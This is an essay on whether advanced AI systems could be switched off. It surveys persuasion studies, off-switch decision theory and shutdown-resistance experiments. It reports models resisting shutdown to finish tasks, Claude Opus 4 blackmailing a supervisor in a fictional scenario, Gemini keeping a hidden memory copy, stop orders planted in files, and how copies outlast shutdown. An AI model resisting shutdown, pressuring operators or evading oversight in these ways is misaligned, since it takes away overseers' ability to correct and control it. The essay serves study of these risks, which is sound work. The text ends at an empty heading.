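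Other people have played since. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, complained that Yudkowsky's rules let a gatekeeper type "k" after every message without reading it, and wrote new rules to forbid this. The complaint is fair for a game, but a real guard could do much the same, and ignoring the system would be a good defence if nobody needed its output. But companies build these systems to be useful, so somebody has to read what they produce.

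Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", but they do count against people's common confidence that they could not be persuaded. Within a few hours, a human persuaded at least two people who had been unable to imagine being persuaded.

### How well AI systems persuade people

Researchers have since measured persuasion by real AI systems, with far larger samples and published methods. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding comparison, with four experiments and 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for about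 eight paid hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the groups of human persuaders. In a test with real money, AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did.

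The AI systems seem to have won mainly by writing more. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI to human length and speed, it matched debaters who had spent eight hours training against the AI that beat them. This suggests an easy precaution for anyone guarding a dangerous system: make it write slowly and briefly. The guard still wouldn't be safe, since those trained debaters shifted opinion by nearly 10 points. The AI's lead over human persuaders was also a little smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points).

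Whether operators would use an off switch depends on how they act, which their opinions don't reliably predict. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to support real petitions. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. The approaches that changed the most minds were not the ones that got the most signatures, and the effect on signing came mostly from people who already sympathised with the cause. Signing a petition is also easy, and the participants were paid to sit through the conversation. An operator who has been told to expect manipulation is harder to persuade, unless they were already reluctant to shut the system down.

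Two other results bear on whether the advantage will grow. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), chatbots moved opinion by 0.203 scale points and human advocates by 0.135, but the humans appeared only in videos of 30 to 60 seconds, so the comparison favors the chatbots. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) provides more direct evidence. In its experiment on nine controversial topics, more capable models were markedly more persuasive, and some of the weaker ones strengthened people's original views.

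These effects are large for short conversations, but far weaker than the persuasion Yudkowsky imagines from a superintelligence, which would easily overcome a person's resistance. None of the experimenters asked a trained operator to break a rule. The evidence makes it plausible that an AI could persuade some guards, but we can infer little from it about any particular guard.

A system that runs for years may need to be able to persuade only some of its guards. Suppose it deals with fifty guards over that time, and each has a 5 percent chance of giving in. If they act independently, the chance that at least one gives in is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. If opening the door takes two guards together, the chance that both give in is 0.25 percent for any one pair and about 12 percent for at least one pair in fifty. The 12 percent figure is too low if the same argument works on both members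 of a pair, but it shows why Yudkowsky's ban on committees matters so much to what his games can prove.

### The reply as an argument

Written out in the same way as the unplug objection, the outwitting reply needs four premises:

1. The AI is far more capable than the people who might stop it.
2. It would act to keep itself running.
3. Some strategy open to it would succeed against those people.
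4. It can find that strategy and carry it out in time.

If all four hold, people cannot switch the system off. Most speakers state the first and treat the others as if they followed from it.

Even the first needs some care, because a system can be very good at one thing and very bad at another. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, has argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, replied to him in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), an article for IEEE Spectrum. Russell pointed out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's standard people are not smarter than chimpanzees. Yet chimpanzees survive because people let them.

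Russell is right that an overall ranking is unnecessary, but his answer also narrows the premise to the claim that the AI is better than humans at the particular things that would keep it running, such as persuading people, breaking into computers and hiding its plans. A system could be superhuman at mathematics and still not know that someone was about to cut its power.

The second premise, which Tyson left out, is that the AI has some reason to resist. Capability alone does not give it one. Yudkowsky and Russell both argue that having goals would, but this argument needs testing against how real systems behave.

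People who object that the reply treats "smarter" as "able to do anything" are attacking the third premise, and they have a point. In noughts and crosses, a player who makes no mistakes can always get at least a draw, however intelligent the opponent is. In chess, a world champion left with only a king will lose to any competent amateur who still has a queen. Whether a player can force a win depends on the position, and skill only helps in finding the win if there is one. The operators of an AI system set up the opening position by choosing the hardware, the network connections and the people with access.

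However, a strong player doesn't need a forced win against an opponent who makes mistakes. In the AI-box games, a gatekeeper who types "no" for two hours cannot lose, so the AI player has no forced win. Yudkowsky, playing the AI, still won three games out of five. A shutdown procedure that would be safe if everyone followed it shows only that the AI could not force a win. People who defend the off switch with such a procedure still have to show that the staff would follow it, even on a bad day and against a very persuasive AI.

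Tyson's chimpanzees have the same problem. Their rule to stay out of the room was sound, but one of them broke it. Still, the comparison gives the people advantages that an AI may lack. They have bananas, a room and freedom to move, and they were not built by chimpanzees who can inspect them and cut off their air. Greater intelligence also doesn't guarantee success, since people are far cleverer than rats but have never managed to rid a large city of them.

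The fourth premise, which speakers pass over most often, is about time. An AI that foresees its shutdown must still act soon enough to prevent it. Harris imagined an AI that wins a researcher's trust by curing his sick child. This might well work, but it would take months, during which someone could become suspicious. At the 2026 debate, Soares said that 10,000 people left naked on the savanna would work their way up to nuclear weapons. In a sense humans did this, but it took tens of thousands of years. Soares answers that computers think much faster than brains, but faster thinking wouldn't necessarily shorten the wait for a person to reply or for a factory to make a part.

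How much time the system has to prepare for a shutdown depends on how it became capable. If its abilities grow gradually under regular checks, it will probably pass through a stage at which it has a reason to prevent a shutdown but cannot yet do so. If its abilities jump between checks, or if it hides them, the operators may never see that stage. A shutdown without warning also gives it less chance to prepare than one that a committee discusses for a week. The AI might learn of the committee's plan by helping to write its emails.

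### Predicting a loss without predicting the moves

Critics also complain that no evidence could refute the reply. Whatever safeguard they propose, defenders of the reply answer that a superhuman AI would think of something the critics have not, and that nobody can know what because the AI would be smarter than everyone. Yudkowsky's secrecy rule has a similar effect, since a gatekeeper's defeat looks more impressive when nobody can examine it.

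Defenders usually answer with an analogy to chess. An amateur playing the best chess program can be sure of losing without being able to predict any of its moves. If he could predict them all, he would play as well as the program does. During Tyson's 2018 debate, a panellist who had watched the program AlphaGo play a human champion at the board game Go in Korea recalled a move that made the experts gasp because they thought it was a mistake. It turned out to be the start of a winning plan that the experts had failed to recognise as they watched.

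This is a good answer to the demand for a detailed story, which Scott Aaronson made in 2023. A person can be right to expect defeat without being able to say how it will come about. But the confidence in chess comes from somewhere. Chess organisations rate players from the results of thousands of games, and under the standard formula a player who is rated *D* points higher can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

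per game, with a draw counting as half. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91 and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. Anyone who doubts the prediction can play the program and find out.

Nobody has rated people and AI systems on how well they would do in a contest over an off switch. The chess formula also assumes that both sides start with the same pieces, and a grandmaster who gives up a queen at the start will usually lose to a good club player. People start with enormous advantages over an AI system because they own the machines, the buildings and the power stations. The reply holds only if the AI's lead in ability is large enough to overcome that handicap. Nobody knows how large a lead that would take, and the success of chess programs against people who start with the same pieces doesn't settle it.

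Evidence could bear on the reply, despite the complaint that none could. Researchers could give successive models the same guarded off switch in a simulation, vary the safeguards, and record how often each model avoids being shut down. If much more capable models did no better than weak ones, that would be evidence against the reply. The persuasion results so far favor the reply, at least where the AI would rely on talking to its operators.

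### Russell's short version

Russell's Spectrum article probably has the best short statement of the reply. He reports that "we can always just switch it off" may be the most common response he hears from AI researchers to worries about superintelligence. He writes that this won't work because a superintelligence "will already have thought of that possibility" and acted to prevent it. It will do so because it knows it can't achieve the objective people gave it if they switch it off, not because it wants to stay alive. He adds that saying people can just switch it off is like saying they can beat AlphaGo by just putting stones on the right squares.

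In three sentences, Russell supplies the motive that was in Harris's podcast but missing from Tyson's account on stage. He is less careful about the step from thinking of a possibility to preventing it. He says "already", which places the system's countermeasures before anyone reaches for the switch. His conclusion follows if the system had the opportunity and the time, but he gives no reason in the passage to think it would have had either.

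His comparison is apt in one way. A player can beat AlphaGo by putting stones on the right squares, but it is hard to know which squares those are. Cutting the power may likewise be simple once someone knows when to do it and to which machines. But AlphaGo is an awkward example for his purpose, because anyone at Google could have turned it off. It was superhuman only at Go and could not affect anything beyond the board. A system that could outwit its operators would need comparable skill in the wider world and some means of acting there.

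Russell also ties the motive to what he calls the standard model of building machines, in which the machine pursues a fixed objective that people have specified. He wants engineers to abandon this model. If they did, or if present-day systems do not fit it very well, a machine might be clever enough to protect its off switch but have no reason to do so.

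## Whether an AI system would act to avoid shutdown

The motive that Russell supplies, an objective that the machine can't achieve once it is off, comes from an older argument.

### The argument from goals

Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, made the argument in 2008 and later applied it to the unplug objection. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), he wrote that when nervous onlookers ask about safety, roboticists commonly answer "We can always unplug it!" He then considered a robot built only to win at chess. The robot can't play while unplugged, so if it ranks possible futures by the chess it wins in them, it ranks a future in which someone unplugs it very low and has a reason to prevent it. If the roboticist keeps trying to unplug it, the robot has a reason to kill him, and its ranking doesn't penalize murder. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016),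 Omohundro reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this reasoning, while some adults at his lectures stood up, red in the face, to object.

Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that some intermediate aims, including staying in existence, would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Stuart Russell illustrated the point with a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Nobody programmed it to value its own survival, but it still has a reason to keep its owner away from the off switch, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes this line and sets it against the view that an AI would have no reason to resist shutdown unless somebody programmed it to preserve itself.

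The argument has four steps:

1. The system chooses actions by how well they serve its goal.
2. Most goals are better served if the system keeps running.
3. So the system has a reason to avoid shutdown.
4. That reason is strong enough to decide what it does.

People often stop at step 3, but only step 4 is about behaviour. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the coffee robot's owner will switch it off on the way, and that it otherwise always succeeds. Disabling the switch raises its chance of delivering the coffee from 95 to 100 percent if doing so carries no risk. If the detour to the switch brings a 10 percent chance of spilling the coffee, the robot's chance of success falls to 90 percent, so it does better to leave the switch alone.

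The reason to avoid shutdown can also disappear at step 2. If a second robot would bring the coffee anyway, switching off the first one doesn't prevent the goal from being achieved. Many AI systems are in this position, since a company can replace one running copy with another in seconds. According to a summary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Bostrom conceded that an agent's need to preserve itself depends heavily on its final goal, and held that keeping the goal unchanged matters more. On this view, a system that expects an identical copy to take over might accept being switched off but have a strong reason to resist retraining.

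### The off-switch game

Russell and three others turned the coffee example into a mathematical game. In it, a robot considers an action that could turn out well or badly for a person. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing her; it can announce its plan and wait, giving her the chance to press the off switch; or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for her, but it isn't sure what that is.

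For illustration, say the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise, and that the person can tell which.

| The robot's choice | If the action is good (90 percent) | If the action is bad (10 percent) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 7 |
| Defer to a faultless person | +10 | 0 | 9 |
| Defer to a person who errs 20 percent of the time | +8 | −4 | 6.8 |

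The robot gains 2 points by deferring to someone who never makes a mistake, because she stops it only when it would have done harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person is fully rational, the robot never does worse by leaving the switch working, and does strictly better whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot benefits because her decision gives it information about what she wants. It would have no such reason to leave itself exposed to lightning, which could also cut the power but would give it no such information.

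With a person who errs 20 percent of the time, however, the robot prefers to act. The break-even error rate in this example is 2/11, or about 18 percent. More generally, if the action is bad with probability *q*, gains *G* when good and loses *L* when bad, a robot that would otherwise act should defer only if the person's error rate is below

*qL* / (*qL* + (1 − *q*)*G*).

A robot that is 99 percent sure its action is good will defer to a person only if that person errs no more than about 2 percent of the time. A robot that is certain of the action's value will willingly defer only to a person who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't always regard this as a defect. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off.

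Deferring to a person who errs 20 percent of the time is worth 2.2 points less than deferring to a faultless one. Stopping good actions accounts for 1.8 of those points, and letting bad ones through accounts for only 0.4. If she never stopped a good action but let every bad one through, deferring would still be worth 7, the same as acting. So in this game, the robot has a reason to disable the switch only if the person sometimes stops good actions.

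A flat error rate also somewhat understates people's reliability. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a person errs mostly when little is at stake, and that she lets an action of value *U* go ahead with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β at 5, she would wrongly stop the +10 action about 12 percent of the time and fail to stop the −20 action less than 2 percent of the time. Deferring to her is worth about 7.9, so the robot does not disable the switch.

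The off-switch game gives engineers a target, a machine that is uncertain about what people want and treats their corrections as evidence. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also assumed that the robot can learn about its objective only from the off switch. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. The result also covers only a robot whose objective is to do what is best for the person, so it gives no reassurance about one whose objective is to win at chess.

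### Thornley's theorem

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at the National University of Singapore, approached the problem from the other side in 2024 and asked which agents would leave a shutdown button alone. His agent can do nothing about the button, in which case somebody may press it. It can also try to prevent the pressing, which makes it less likely, or try to bring it about. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the six assumptions:

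- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It favours higher chances of things it prefers.
- Shifting probability between outcomes it rates equally makes no difference to it.
- It plans ahead by predicting its own later choices.
- It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens as a result.

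Given these assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and will reliably try to get the button pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen afterward.

Suppose an agent values staying on at 10 and shutdown at 4, and the button has a 50 percent chance of being pressed if the agent does nothing. Doing nothing then has an expected value of 7. If the agent can cut the chance of a press to 10 percent, the expected value rises to 9.4. The agent would still interfere if it valued shutdown at 9.99, because interfering changes only the odds in this example. The theorem therefore applies even to an agent with a slight preference for staying on, provided it can lower the odds of a press without any other effect.

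One way to keep an AI system from resisting shutdown is to build it without a preference for staying on. Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others have trained simple game-playing agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length, so that they have no preference about how long they run. In one type of game, the agent collects coins on a grid and can press a button to delay the end. The researchers rewarded it for being equally likely to choose each length. The agents learned to choose each length with nearly equal probability and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had.

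Thorstad thinks this sacrifices too much performance. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game and ten in a long one. An ordinary agent always delays the end and collects ten, while the neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages 5.5. The neutral agent still gets a perfect usefulness score, because the researchers compare its result with the best possible one for the length it chose. Cullen and her colleagues acknowledge the difference. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely ordinary agents are to resist shutdown, a question Thorstad thinks people have answered too quickly.

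### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Thorstad, also a philosopher, examines the claim that a malfunctioning AI would be hard to switch off. He argues that this claim supports fears of extinction only if it is hard to build a capable agent that would accept shutdown specifically when its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. He finds that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems show this without large further assumptions.

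His simplest objection is that other goals can outweigh a reason for self-preservation. If a coffee robot also cares about its owner's wishes, then when she tells it to stop, it has a reason to stop as well as a reason to keep going. That staying on serves one of its goals doesn't settle which reason is stronger. Gallow, another philosopher, has used decision theory to test the instrumental argument, considering agents whose basic desires are chosen at random. Thorstad lists this work among the challenges to the argument.

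Defenders can accept this and ask how anyone would know that an AI system has the right goals and gives them enough weight. *The Shutdown Problem*, a forum post on designing agents that people can shut down, argues that making agents always do what people want has so far proved difficult. It adds that without big advances in understanding models' internal workings, it would also be hard to tell whether developers had succeeded. Thorstad answers that an agent can fall well short of perfect obedience and still stop when people emphatically warn it of disaster. He compares such an agent to his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants but will not eat him.

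He is right that obeying a stop order requires much less than perfect alignment. But the comparison with a dog favors his argument, because people have bred dogs for thousands of years and know a great deal about how they behave, and an owner can usually hold on to the lead.

Thorstad's other main objection is that even if an agent would resist shutdown in some situations, it might not resist when catastrophe is at stake. An existential catastrophe would wreck most goals that involve people. A shutdown request also changes what the agent should believe, since people rarely make urgent requests without a reason. He again gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it but drops it when asked. Thornley's theorem describes an agent's preferences before anyone has asked it to stop. Once asked, an agent that takes the request as a sign of danger, or that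 cares about respecting it, might prefer to comply.

There are two good replies. An off switch matters most when the agent's own judgement has failed, and an agent about to cause a catastrophe by mistake may think the situation is ordinary, so its behaviour in ordinary situations is relevant evidence. Thorstad would say that the shutdown request should correct the mistake, but how far it does so depends on how much the agent trusts the people making it. The off-switch robot that was 99 percent sure of itself, for example, would override anyone with an error rate much above 2 percent.

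The other reply is that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties under realistic conditions, as *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) points out. Nobody can stage a real catastrophe to see whether a model accepts shutdown. The lack of evidence from such tests is therefore a poor reason for confidence, although Thorstad's narrower point, that the case remains unproved, still holds.

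He is most persuasive against a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume that training determines how an agent behaves in situations it has met but doesn't constrain its behaviour elsewhere, and that every reward function that fits the training is equally likely. In a new situation, the agent can shut down or move to one of several states that it can keep returning to. If a reward function favours shutdown, swapping its reward for shutdown with its reward for one of those states will make an agent that values future rewards enough stay on. With nine such states, at most about one reward function in ten favours shutdown.

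Thorstad compares this to saying that someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes might well steal an albino snake because they have never encountered one. Trained models do apply what they have learned to new cases. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar objection to earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that knowing what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values reveals little about what it will actually do.

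However, models don't always generalise from their training as their trainers intended. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, searched automatically for sets of about 150 ordinary-looking training examples that would cause some unrelated behaviour. They found 6,575 such sets covering eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown. Machine-learning researchers who read a sample and tried to predict a behaviour it would cause were right 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Because Ye and colleagues searched for these sets deliberately, the count doesn't measure how often such accidents happen in normal training. But a developer could give a model a tendency to resist shutdown without any reader of the training data noticing.

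### Thirteen models and a shutdown notice

Thorstad treats an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues as the leading study of whether AI systems resist shutdown. The researchers gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to request the next problem. Partway through, the model learned that its next request would trigger a script that shut it down. The researchers counted it as resisting if it still went on to answer further questions. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

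These models were told to finish a task and were not told to allow the shutdown, which makes their resistance less surprising. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 percent when they explained that the instruction applied even if the shutdown interfered with the task, and to 2 percent only when they stated that it had priority over "literally any other instruction."

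Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, suspected that the instructions were still unclear. They added an explanation that the model could comply by continuing to request the next problem. All three leading models they tested then stopped resisting shutdown, even when told that it would be followed by deletion and replacement with something more capable. Thorstad thinks this last version gives the model a good reason to stop. A drive to survive should also be most visible in this version, so the result is evidence against such a drive in those three models.

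Thorstad also argues against alarm on the grounds that nothing harmful was at stake in the task, that this was a single study, and that the persistent problem lay largely with one of the thirteen models. He thinks the results from the other twelve could even count as evidence against widespread resistance.

That last step is too generous, because three of the thirteen models resisted shutdown nearly every time until they were told not to. An instruction that overrides a motive doesn't prove that the motive was absent. The model may still factor in that staying on would help it finish the task, but give the instruction more weight. A clear instruction is enough for this test, but whoever writes an agent's instructions would have to foresee every unwanted step that might help with a task, and some may be less obvious than avoiding shutdown.

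### The blackmail scenario

In a better-known Anthropic experiment from 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues placed models from many developers in fictional companies and gave them access to company emails. In the version that drew most attention, the emails showed that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the AI down at 5 p.m. In up to 96 percent of trials, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Fortune (2025) reported that in a harsher version, most of the models were willing to take actions that led to an executive's death when they faced both replacement and a conflict with the executive's goals.

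The model in this scenario resists by putting pressure on the person who controls the switch, as the outwitting reply predicts. But the researchers had given it a deadline, a guilty secret and the means to use it. The setup resembles the start of a thriller, and there is some evidence that the models treated it as fiction.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause of the behaviour. Anthropic's safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted mostly of chat conversations, with almost no examples of a model using tools on its own. The researchers concluded that in unfamiliar situations of that kind, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs tend to in the stories in its training data. In a related test of whether models would sabotage research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved markedly more often when the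 AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

The results of the remedies they tried fit this explanation. Further training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Training on examples that closely resembled the tests lowered misbehaviour, averaged over three tests, only from 22 to 15 percent, but the figure fell to about 3 percent when the model's answers in those examples also explained its values. Training on a much smaller set of conversations in which the model advises a person facing an ethical dilemma worked equally well.

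According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail on this test. That record is less reassuring because Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) also reports that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0 to about 7 percent when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test, so some of its good behaviour apparently depended on that recognition. Anthropic also concedes that its checks cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

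### Newer models in ordinary work

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2025. The broadest test of newer models is in *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026). The team, which includes Thornley, took recordings of agents working on programming tasks, inserted a stop request at some point in the recording, and asked a model to continue from there. Seven models faced six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 recordings, for 63,000 tests in all. The requests ranged from a plain "stop now" to a notice that the task had been cancelled.

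An agent that reads files and web pages may encounter an attacker's text disguised as an order, so it has good reason to doubt a sudden command to stop. Biyani and colleagues addressed this problem, which earlier tests had left open, by giving the models a way to check whether a request carried the trusted operator's digital signature. With that check available, the models failed to stop in 0.8 percent of tests on one standard set of programming tasks, 3.6 percent on another, and 1.4 percent on recordings of real developers' sessions.

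The 3.6 percent comes from Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The researchers ran two other experiments on it. In one, models received the same requests but had no way to check them. In the other, the researchers hid a stop request in a file or search result that the model would read, and the right response was to ignore it.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available (percent) | Failed to stop, no check (percent) | Stopped for a planted request (out of 32) |
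|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7 | 47.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5 | 6.7 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1 | 4.0 | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3 | 3.7 | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 1 |

Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of requests to stop when it couldn't verify them, but obeyed every one when it could. It also stopped for only one planted request. This looks much more like caution about strangers than a desire to keep running. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped readily for its operators and almost as readily for anyone who could add a sentence to a file. Such an agent is easy to switch off, but a company could hardly rely on it to guard a network.

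On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason models gave for failing to stop was doubt about who was asking, which appeared in 39 percent of those cases. Most of these came from Qwen, which seldom used the signature check. Doubt doesn't explain every case, because in fewer than 1 percent of all tests in each setting, models confirmed that a request was genuine and carried on. In the developers' sessions, 26 percent of the responses that failed to stop put the task first, and 8 percent said the work was nearly done. Another 18.5 percent agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing, which may reflect confusion about the answer format.

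When Kimi K3 was warned that its budget was almost spent and then explicitly ordered to terminate, it treated this as a reason to hurry, writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Without the signature check, the model simply kept working in 77 percent of failures, so an operator who watched only for refusals would have missed most of them.

These tests measure whether a model stops when asked. An operator whose agent ignores the request can still end the process, and nothing the models did in these tests could have prevented that. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would get a perfect score. Low figures here are encouraging evidence of day-to-day obedience, but they don't rule out the kind of interference with the shutdown mechanism that Schlatter's team found.

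Artificial settings weaken nearly all of this research. Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to judge how much each transcript looked like a test, on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard programming tasks scored around 0.95 or higher. The developers' sessions scored 0.79, similar to real use, even with the stop request included. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and did not have high confidence that any of the results would carry over to real use. They rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of self-preservation.

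### Survival, unfinished work or a story

An AI system might resist shutdown because it tends to preserve itself, because it is trying to finish a task, or because it is playing a role in which resistance is expected. A system that doubts who is giving the order can behave the same way, although this can hardly be called resistance.

The best explanation for the resistance in the maths experiment is that the models were trying to finish their task. Their resistance depended on how the instructions prioritised the task and the shutdown, and it disappeared when the priority was clear, even for models facing deletion. Role-play better explains the blackmail scenario, because the AI's name and the stories in its training greatly affected its behaviour.

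Self-preservation is harder to isolate. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a test in which a model sees performance figures for a system in use and for a better replacement, and must recommend one. It answers once in the role of each system, with the same figures both times. If it recommends the replacement only when it is in the replacement's role, merit can't explain the difference. But the model could still be role-playing, acting as it expects a system in its assigned role to act.

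The same doubt applies to the most suggestive case that Lynch and colleagues describe. In a simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro had instructions to accept shutdown gracefully. When the operator began winding it down, the model saved a copy of its memory, and when the operator later asked for the copy to be removed, it kept a hidden one. An unfinished task doesn't explain this behaviour very well. But the researchers were deliberately looking for failures and had modelled the scenario on an agent already notorious for acting independently.

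The finding that a model was "only" finishing its task is closer to an example of the instrumental argument than to the rebuttal people often take it for. Russell's robot interferes with its off switch because somebody asked it for coffee, even though it has no wish to survive. The experiments do challenge step 4, the claim that the reason to avoid shutdown is strong enough to decide what the system does. Most of the models tested in 2026 nearly always obeyed a clear and verifiable order to stop.

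The remedy depends on why a model resists shutdown. If the cause is its instructions, whoever writes them can give shutdown priority and let the agent verify a shutdown order. If the model is role-playing, trainers can change the stories it learns from. Until then, role-play is no less dangerous than other causes, because an agent that acts out a thriller with access to a real email account sends real emails. A goal that a model picked up in training and that no instruction mentioned would be much harder to deal with. Biyani and colleagues gave their models goals only through the task, and they expect agents with misaligned goals from training may resist more.

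## Stopping a system that runs in many places

Even if an AI system obeys every order to stop, copies that don't receive the order will keep running. Whether people can reach every copy depends mostly on where the copies are and who owns the computers they run on.

### How companies serve a large model

When someone sends a message to a popular chatbot, software called a load balancer picks a data centre with spare capacity and forwards the message to one of the copies of the model running there. A large model's weights are usually too big for a single GPU, the chip that does most of the calculation, so each copy runs on several. Each copy answers many people at once, and the company adds or removes copies as demand rises and falls.

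The restart software compares the number of running copies with a target set by engineers. If the target is 500 and one machine fails, the software counts 499 and starts a replacement. If a whole site loses power, the load balancers send its traffic to other sites. The quick way to stop the model is therefore to set the target to zero at every site and refuse new requests, which takes a few commands if one team has authority over all the sites. Where cloud firms also sell the model, each firm has to do the same on its own machines.

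Many people use a model through products built by other companies, which send requests to the model over the internet. If the product is an agent, the customer often runs the program that carries out the model's instructions, such as editing files or making payments. When the developer stops the model, that program receives no more instructions, but jobs it has already scheduled still run. Some customers set their software to switch to a rival's model when the first one stops responding. The agent then continues with different weights, and the first model's developer cannot stop it.

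### Who holds the weights and who owns the machines

Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, divides AI systems into three levels of complexity. At the first, an operator has full control of a centralised system, and Abbass considers an emergency shutdown "theoretically and practically possible". At the other two, which he calls decentralised, AI programs have permission to act on other software, files, machines or whole systems. Stopping everything there would be much harder, according to an AFP report in RTL Today.

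Abbass's levels depend on what a system can act on. It also matters who holds the weights. A model running on a laptop with no special permissions is easy for the laptop's owner to stop, but if the weights are public, its developer can't stop it at all. Taking both things into account gives four cases:

| Case | What a stop requires | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| One operator holds the weights and runs every copy | Setting the number of copies to zero at every site | A copy that the operator has lost track of |
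| One operator runs every copy, but its agents act on other people's systems | The same, and the owners of those systems must revoke the agents' access and remove what they left behind | Nobody traces the damage to the operator |
| Anyone can download the weights | Everyone running a copy must stop it, or their hosting company must | Copies on private machines, and new downloads |
| The system copies itself onto machines without permission | Defenders must find and clean every infected machine and fix the flaws that let the system in | One missed copy that spreads again |

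Stopping every copy of an open-weight model is seldom necessary. If one person's copy does something dangerous, stopping that copy may be enough, since thousands of people running the same file for their own purposes don't form a single system. A complete stop matters if the fault is in the weights themselves, such as a harmful tendency introduced in training. The developer can then publish a warning and a corrected version, but can't make anyone use the new version. The fault may also be hard to notice. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that people can use and modify open models with little oversight.

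Nicolas Papernot, a computer security researcher at the University of Toronto, explained the last case to AFP with the example of a computer worm, malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine. Whoever deploys an ordinary agent can stop it by denying it computing power, Papernot said, but people would have to interrupt all copies of an AI-driven worm simultaneously, "device by device by device".

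### The July 2026 incident

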